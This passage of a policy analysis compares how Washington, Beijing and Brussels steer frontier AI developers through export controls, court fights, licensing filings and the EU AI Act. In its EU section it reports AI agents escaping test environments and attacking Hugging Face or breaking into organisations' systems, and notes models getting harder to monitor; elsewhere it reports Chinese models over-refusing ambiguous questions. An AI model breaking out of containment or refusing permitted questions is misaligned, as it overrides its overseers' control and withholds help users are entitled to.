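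Gold reports that Anthropic and the government had addressed undisclosed risks before the partial release of Mythos, but she lists no commitments Anthropic made in return for the end of the controls. The directive clearly changed what Anthropic released and to whom for 18 days, but it is much harder to say whether it also improved Fable's safeguards.

Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the directive damaged the administration's plan to export American AI, and recalls the commercial harm that American technology firms suffered under President Obama after revelations about surveillance. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, several European politicians responded to the directive by calling for AI systems under European control.

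### A request to OpenAI

In June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI accepted a restricted launch but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The restrictions on both companies ended within weeks through informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

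Gold's report mentions no legal basis for the request. The administration may not have needed one, because it had just shown what it could do to a developer's models with a letter. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes the two companies' experience as a mix of export-control threats, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other.

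### The framework that Washington kept private

On 4 August officials presented the voluntary framework from Executive Order 14409 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting and from press reports. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) brings these accounts together.

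By these accounts, the framework covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers hand over a model nearly ready for launch, and the government has up to 30 days to review it. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

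The limit on employees could matter more than the delay because, if it works as reported, it interrupts internal deployment. But by the time it applies, the firm has finished most of the training and may already have used earlier versions for months.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This helps firms trying to catch up, because their open-weight models face no review, though some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most would also go unreviewed.

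In the earlier example of a model that earns $10 billion a year, a 30-day worldwide delay would cost about $0.8 billion if the lost sales never returned, while an 18-day shutdown would cost about $0.5 billion. A developer that knew a shutdown would end so soon might skip the review and risk being shut down. On 12 June, however, Anthropic did not know when its shutdown would end, and an open-ended ban is a far stronger threat. A developer can also reduce the cost of the review by preparing its launch during the review.

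### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The administration had less success when it tried to change Anthropic's terms for selling to the military. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

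On 3 March 2026, after the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work on military contracts. The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Claude and set a 30 September deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic.

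Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The government won, by two judges to one |

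The California judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the appeals court reviewing the other designation concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy had nothing to do with it.

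Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the two judges in the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that FASCSA applies even if a supplier has no hostile intentions, while the dissenting judge thought the law requires hostile intent.

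The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery before the court ruled. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedures FASCSA requires before an exclusion, calling it a harmless error.

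Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

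The designation punished Anthropic without getting the contract term the Pentagon wanted. One reason may be that the contract's full value was only about 0.6 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The company loses more if contractors drop Claude from their other work as a precaution, but even that risk did not make it give in.

Other developers may react differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling could let the government use a law meant for compromised suppliers against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way. A developer that sells more to the military than Anthropic does, or has less money for lawyers, might accept the disputed term without contesting it. The pressure would then loosen the developer's restrictions on the use of its models, so an effective lever can make developers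 less cautious.

### The Accord and the trade commission

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls and teams, create an independent committee to oversee the teams, and work with independent outside auditors. The Accord is voluntary, though iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

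A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The Accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

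These promises cover more of what happens inside a firm than the 30-day review does. They are also easier to verify, at least superficially, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will take much longer to learn whether the auditor can see anything important, or whether a company would delay a model because of the auditor's findings.

A voluntary promise can later acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. This could matter in a lawsuit over harm that a model caused.

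The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, may offer another route. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the FTC has policed unfair and deceptive business practices online since the 1990s, filling a gap left by the lack of a general federal privacy law. If a developer falsely told the public that it followed the Accord, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers. But the agency would have to gather evidence and win a case or negotiate a settlement, so this route is far slower than a letter from the Commerce Department.

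### What the instruments changed

| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Change in conduct | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive | Export-control law | Hours | Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide | 18 days |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | None stated | Before launch | OpenAI restricted its first release | Weeks |
| Supply-chain designation | FASCSA and Title 10 | Months, through contractors | Anthropic refused the disputed term and sued | FASCSA ban in force; courts blocked the other |
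| Executive Order 14409 | President's authority over agencies | Two months to a framework | Developers agreed to reviews of up to 30 days | Since August |
| White House Accord | None; voluntary | Three months to the first deadline | Promised teams, auditors and committees | Starts 31 December |
| FTC investigation | Consumer protection and competition law | Slow | None known | Not applicable |

Washington's quickest successes all concerned the release of models. Judging by their known terms, none of the six instruments limits what a developer may train or requires it to protect model weights from theft. These results fit the earlier prediction that Washington would rarely impose lasting duties. The August framework doesn't contradict that prediction, because the developers agreed to it.

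### Fast, opaque and unstable

Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) studied this way of governing before it was applied to frontier models. The title of their paper, *Presidential Regulation*, refers to cases in which a president uses his own powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies to regulate the economy. Courts review such actions less strictly than ordinary agency rules. Meyer and Sitaraman find the results less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or normal rulemaking, but they expect presidents to use the method more, partly because judges have become stricter with agencies.

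Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this description to the June restrictions, and it fits well. The letter Anthropic received gave no details, so other developers could not learn from it which flaws would get their own models restricted, and the government reversed the policy in under three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and says it undercuts safety efforts worldwide. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, objected that so few facts about the decision were public.

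Some developers now agree. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report in which executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called the new regime worse than anything his predecessor proposed. The Biden administration had required developers to share their safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Trump scrapped that requirement, and in June his officials had to deal with this problem after Fable was on sale.

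Anthropic's treatment also gives developers a reason to share less, because the company had shown the government its model before release and lost it anyway. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, whose author opposes licensing, compares the government's power to a sword hanging over every laboratory. He suspects that the episode may even help Anthropic by setting a precedent for the pre-release licensing he says the company has long wanted.

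There is still a case for acting this way. If Amazon had found a way to turn Fable into a tool for attacking hospitals, a government that needed months to write a rule would have acted too late. The Commerce Department stopped access within hours, then reopened it in stages, starting with approved organisations. It could also correct a mistake quickly, whereas Congress may take years to repeal a bad law. When members of Congress from both parties asked whether BIS should write clearer rules in advance, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

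The argument from speed is strongest for recalling a dangerous model and much weaker for duties that take years to carry out. A developer that must rebuild its security to keep foreign spies away from its models will spend the money more readily if it expects the duty to outlast the current commerce secretary. Congress could also keep the emergency power but limit it, for example by letting an order take effect at once while requiring written reasons within a few days and prompt review by a judge. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

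### Over or around a veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 55 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants to slow AI development, counts at least 250 and 56.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
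|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 or 5 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 or 12 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 34 to 40 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He names three Republicans who have pushed for action, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, whose votes would leave Democrats only one or two short. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, so a bill would probably also need enough support to override his veto.

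Wiblin thinks this is most plausible for measures aimed at China. Congress could order developers to secure their trained parameters against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models. Such a law would affect security and training, neither of which the president's instruments have affected. Wiblin also sees majorities in both parties for stronger export controls on chips and for action against smuggling. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for shutting models down. He does not yet see a supermajority for rules strict enough to slow the leading developers, and guesses that creating one would take another shocking incident.

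Other proposals have no obvious path past the president. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told readers of Nolan's newsletter that she supports the move because she wants AI governance in an agency that the public can see and question. A draft that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers would override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators. After the draft leaked and drew criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

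Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Frontier AI has no such laws or agency, and they want Congress to create an expert agency first.

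Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that fund the government. Wiblin's main suggestion is more money for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal body that tests AI models. This would make the government more likely to notice a problem, though it would not require developers to do anything. The Senate can also reject nominees for posts that deal with AI.

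Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Wiblin wants committees to question OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to examine how developers test models before release and how the Commerce Department decides on chip exports. The law firm is already advising companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new year and to ensure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress.

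## How does Beijing steer Chinese developers?

A Chinese developer needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. American law does not require this of the developer's American competitors. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described information control as a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

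### How a chatbot gets approved

The process has two stages, algorithm filing and large-model filing (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*). A developer first files its algorithm online, with identity documents and a security self-assessment. If the public can use the service, the developer then files the model as well, which involves meetings with the local CAC office and tests of the model. Pi and colleagues note that this mixture of paperwork and meetings has no explicit legal basis.

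*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes the second stage based on accounts from lawyers who had guided companies through it. The developer hands over its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its own test questions. It also gives officials accounts to try the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

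Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing requirement amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms only had to register, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots, the evidence favours Sheehan. A firm that skips the filing may be unable to launch, and it may be fined or removed from app stores. In extreme cases, the people responsible face criminal charges.

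A national standard for the content tests took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions it should not answer.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted only 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file.

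The number of refusals is unknown because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a developer cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and reapply. The burden is mostly delay. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* put the usual wait at two to five months. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), officials in the city of Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut their average to two months. That is still twice as long as Washington's voluntary 30-day review.

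### What firms changed for the rules on human-like AI

On 15 July 2026, new CAC rules took effect for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Workplace assistants are exempt. Providers must warn users about excessive use and step in when someone seems addicted, as The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* explains. Providers may not encourage dependence that crowds out real relationships, or train models on sensitive conversations.

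The largest developers acted before the deadline. Tencent removed custom personas from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Alibaba announced that it would switch off Qwen's human-like agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July. ByteDance took the agent feature of Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, offline on 15 July and gave users until 15 October to view their old data. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance cited only "product function adjustments" for Doubao, but Chinese state media confirmed that the firms were complying with the rules.

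ByteDance did not leave the business altogether, since Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Other companies seem slow to seek or get approval for such products. Only one of the 133 services the CAC accepted in September and October was human-like.

Three of China's biggest technology companies obeyed quickly, but obeying was fairly easy because they could switch off a feature without changing the model beneath it. The ban on training with sensitive conversations could be a bigger burden, and outsiders have no easy way to check whether the companies follow it.

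### Pressure without a published rule

Much less is on the record about chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Developers have since gained more domestic options. UDN's *從「嘗鮮」漸變日常幫手 陸生成式AI用戶突破7億人* (2026) cites an official report of a working cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with Chinese technology. DeepSeek is reportedly designing its own chip (Human Rights in China, 2026). American export controls also push developers toward domestic chips, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to Beijing's guidance.

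State money and party organisation are better documented, but their effects are not. A state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a seat on its board. Company law requires firms to let Communist Party organisations operate inside them. Neither fact shows whether a director or a party secretary has ever changed what a developer trained or released. The purpose of the subsidies is clearer, since they reward firms for registering their algorithms. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each one.

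Beijing may also be restricting foreign investment. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a report that American investors now need government approval to invest in Moonshot AI, StepFun or ByteDance. The best-documented travel limits on people in the industry concern two founders of Manus.

### Manus: leaving China without escaping it

Manus, which sells an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding, is not a frontier developer, but a frontier developer might copy its move out of China. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move also avoided American restrictions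 on investing in Chinese AI firms. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

It is unclear how completely Manus had left China when it was sold. IBTimes UK cites a New York Times report that Manus's development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time. Chinese officials use the term "Singapore washing" for registering a company abroad while its engineers stay in China.

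Several Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the sale. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that the investigation covered export controls and technology transfer.

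Meta had already completed its purchase of Manus and built some of the technology into its products when China ordered the deal undone. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a finished deal is hard to undo, and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. Meta undid the deal anyway. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by 12 June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete user data generated since 29 December.

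Beijing was able to apply its law abroad in this case even though neither the buyer nor the seller was headquartered in China. Two founders were in the country, and regulators claimed authority over technology that Chinese teams had developed. It is hard to know how much each factor mattered, because Meta has not explained why it complied. The order cancelled the sale but did not reverse the move to Singapore.

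### Content and dangerous capabilities

Chinese and foreign models answer political questions differently. In a PNAS Nexus study, researchers put more than a hundred such questions to both. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate reached 22 percent, more than double that of comparable foreign models, according to tportal's *Kineski AI chatbotovi izbjegavaju politička pitanja, mijenjaju temu ili ponavljaju službene stavove*. The rate for two other Chinese models was about 8 percent. The researchers cautioned that training data from a different language and culture may explain part of the gap.

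The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Some of this behavior is probably excess caution. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models on 2,303 questions and attributed high compliance to their refusing anything ambiguous or borderline.

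There is much less evidence that Beijing controls dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and the developer had published the result by launch day for only nine, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Developers may have run other tests privately or shown results to the government. But officials began building a state-led safety benchmark for large models only in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, and its stated concerns include data leaks and false answers.

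The approval process would miss many of these dangers even with better tests. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2023 rules cover services for the public and exclude internal research and use. According to ChinaTalk, overseas operations also fall outside the registry. A developer could therefore train a model, use it internally for a year and sell it abroad without a filing. A pass mark of 95 percent is also a poor safeguard against a model that explains how to make a pathogen, though it makes sense for political content, where officials can delete the occasional bad answer.

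These findings mostly fit the earlier prediction that Chinese firms would comply quickly with political controls, while the state would be lenient where a rule would slow progress. The two-month wait fits slightly less well because it delays products, but a developer can keep training during the wait and may launch overseas first.

### Why Beijing favours open weights

The Chinese government worries a great deal about what chatbots say, but it lets developers publish models that anyone can alter, partly because the CAC controls the public services that use them. Someone who downloads a Chinese model and offers it to the public in China still has to file or register, and can lose permission later.

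Whether a Chinese model refuses a question can depend on the service used to reach it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions as "high risk" when researchers used Moonshot's own connection, but answered all of them through an intermediary. At least some of the filtering therefore took place outside the model. Foreigners who run the weights themselves may avoid that filtering, which matters less to a regulator concerned with Chinese public opinion.

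Open release also serves Beijing's wish for influence and technological independence. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering research centre, reports that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide when officials discussed the open-source industry at a government press conference in July 2026. A developer short of chips has a further reason to publish its model, because foreign customers can then run it on their own computers. But a developer cannot take back a release, so a government more concerned about dangerous capabilities might judge open release less favourably.

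### Can the state steer its firms at will?

The CAC has trouble getting smaller firms to comply, even though the Manus order and the shutdown of AI companions suggest that Beijing can make developers obey. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that by July 2026 a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of services and applications that the CAC and its local offices had approved by October. The two counts may cover different kinds of product, but they suggest that many small operators ignore the rules or don't know them.

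Officials also want different things. The science ministry led China's early push into AI, while the CAC had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Cities compete for AI companies, which gives them a reason to subsidise filings and speed them up. In 2024 the head of the CAC promised to reduce firms' compliance costs.

So far, there is little sign that Beijing's control has deterred investors in general. AI companies in the city of Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reported that founders across China set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the same period, 28 percent more than a year earlier. In July, three months after the Manus order,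 Merits & Tree noted that Zhipu had raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares in Hong Kong.

These figures are weak evidence about the harm the order caused. They mix domestic and foreign capital, most of the half-year had passed before the NDRC acted, and the city gave no comparison with 2025. The order hurts founders who hoped to sell to an American buyer, and Small reports that it alarmed them and their investors.

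The effect on staff is even harder to measure. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders now know "if you start in China, you stay in China". A founder who believes him can give up on a foreign sale or leave China before writing any code. Beijing would have far less hold over a company its citizens started in Singapore, and there is no registry of the people who make that choice.

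## Can access to a large market move developers?

The EU is home to at most one frontier developer, Mistral, so it has to influence the others mainly by setting conditions for selling to Europeans. Its AI Act applies to any company in the world that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws that also rely partly on control over access to their markets.

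### What the AI Act asks for

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic steps involved. Its developer must:

- keep technical documentation on matters such as training data, computing power and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
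- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The Act puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", the potential to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses this risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission decides whether to accept a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk.

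Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers it runs on. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission is concerned about, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

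Publishing the weights under a free licence exempts smaller models from some of the paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers a frontier open-weight model in Europe therefore has the same duties as OpenAI.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exemption matters less every month because developers replace their models quickly.

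### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission can escalate in stages. It can first demand documents, and a developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones risks a fine. It can then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, who may ask for access to the source code, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

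The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, so it is irrelevant to the largest developers.

Two incidents gave the Commission an early reason to act. In mid-July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an EU official saying both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

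The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose company represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the Commission announced them. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that one set of questions, on safety, went to about ten developers of the most advanced models. The other, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

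After the companies answered the safety questions, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more on 6 November. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

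Virkkunen explained the second round in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Commission is already having trouble noticing violations, which in the earlier calculation a government had to do before it could prove or punish them.

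Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. By late November the Commission had announced no fine or recall under its new powers.

Two cases under other EU laws suggest how enforcement might go. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may treat competitors. By September, Google had stopped favouring its other services in its search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The second case is less encouraging. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, and it had not finished by December. X had to assess its own service's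 risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

The AI Act also relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to independently verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure test environments, which would help, but it would still need access to each model.

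### What developers did

#### Signing the Code of Practice

A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab 48.

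Developers gave up little by signing. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met all their commitments. A developer that did not sign still had the same legal duties and had to persuade the Commission that its own methods of meeting them were adequate.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which mostly covered work that its larger competitors were already doing. It objected to the copyright rules, which would affect what it trains on.

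#### Holding products back

The best-known European delays began before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and most of them concerned other laws.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a launch in 180 other countries and territories | Privacy law |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, arrived in March 2025 with fewer features | Privacy law |
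| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences from September 2024 excluded users based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, in Meta's words; privacy law was a central concern |

Developers may have delayed some products in anticipation of the Act, but these cases are poor evidence that it caused delays. They do show that developers find it easy to hold a product back in Europe alone, since none of the three companies delayed these launches worldwide.

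Developers also have limited power to withhold an open-weight model from a market. Meta could forbid Europeans to use Llama under its licence, but it could not prevent them from finding a copy online.

#### Rewriting safety documents

In a safety framework, a developer describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and Meta and xAI released theirs in February 2025. The AI Act therefore did not create the practice, although developers may have expected a law to require it eventually.

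The best time to look for an effect of the Act alone is between August 2025, when its duties began, and January 2026, when California's began. Two changes in those months suggest the Act may have had an effect. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finalising its framework, but published the final version in August, weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter. In September, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the Code had said every signatory must assess.

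Neither company said the Code was the reason. xAI was already overdue, and Google DeepMind had studied manipulation for years. If the Code did contribute, the change applied worldwide at once, because each company uses one framework for all its markets.

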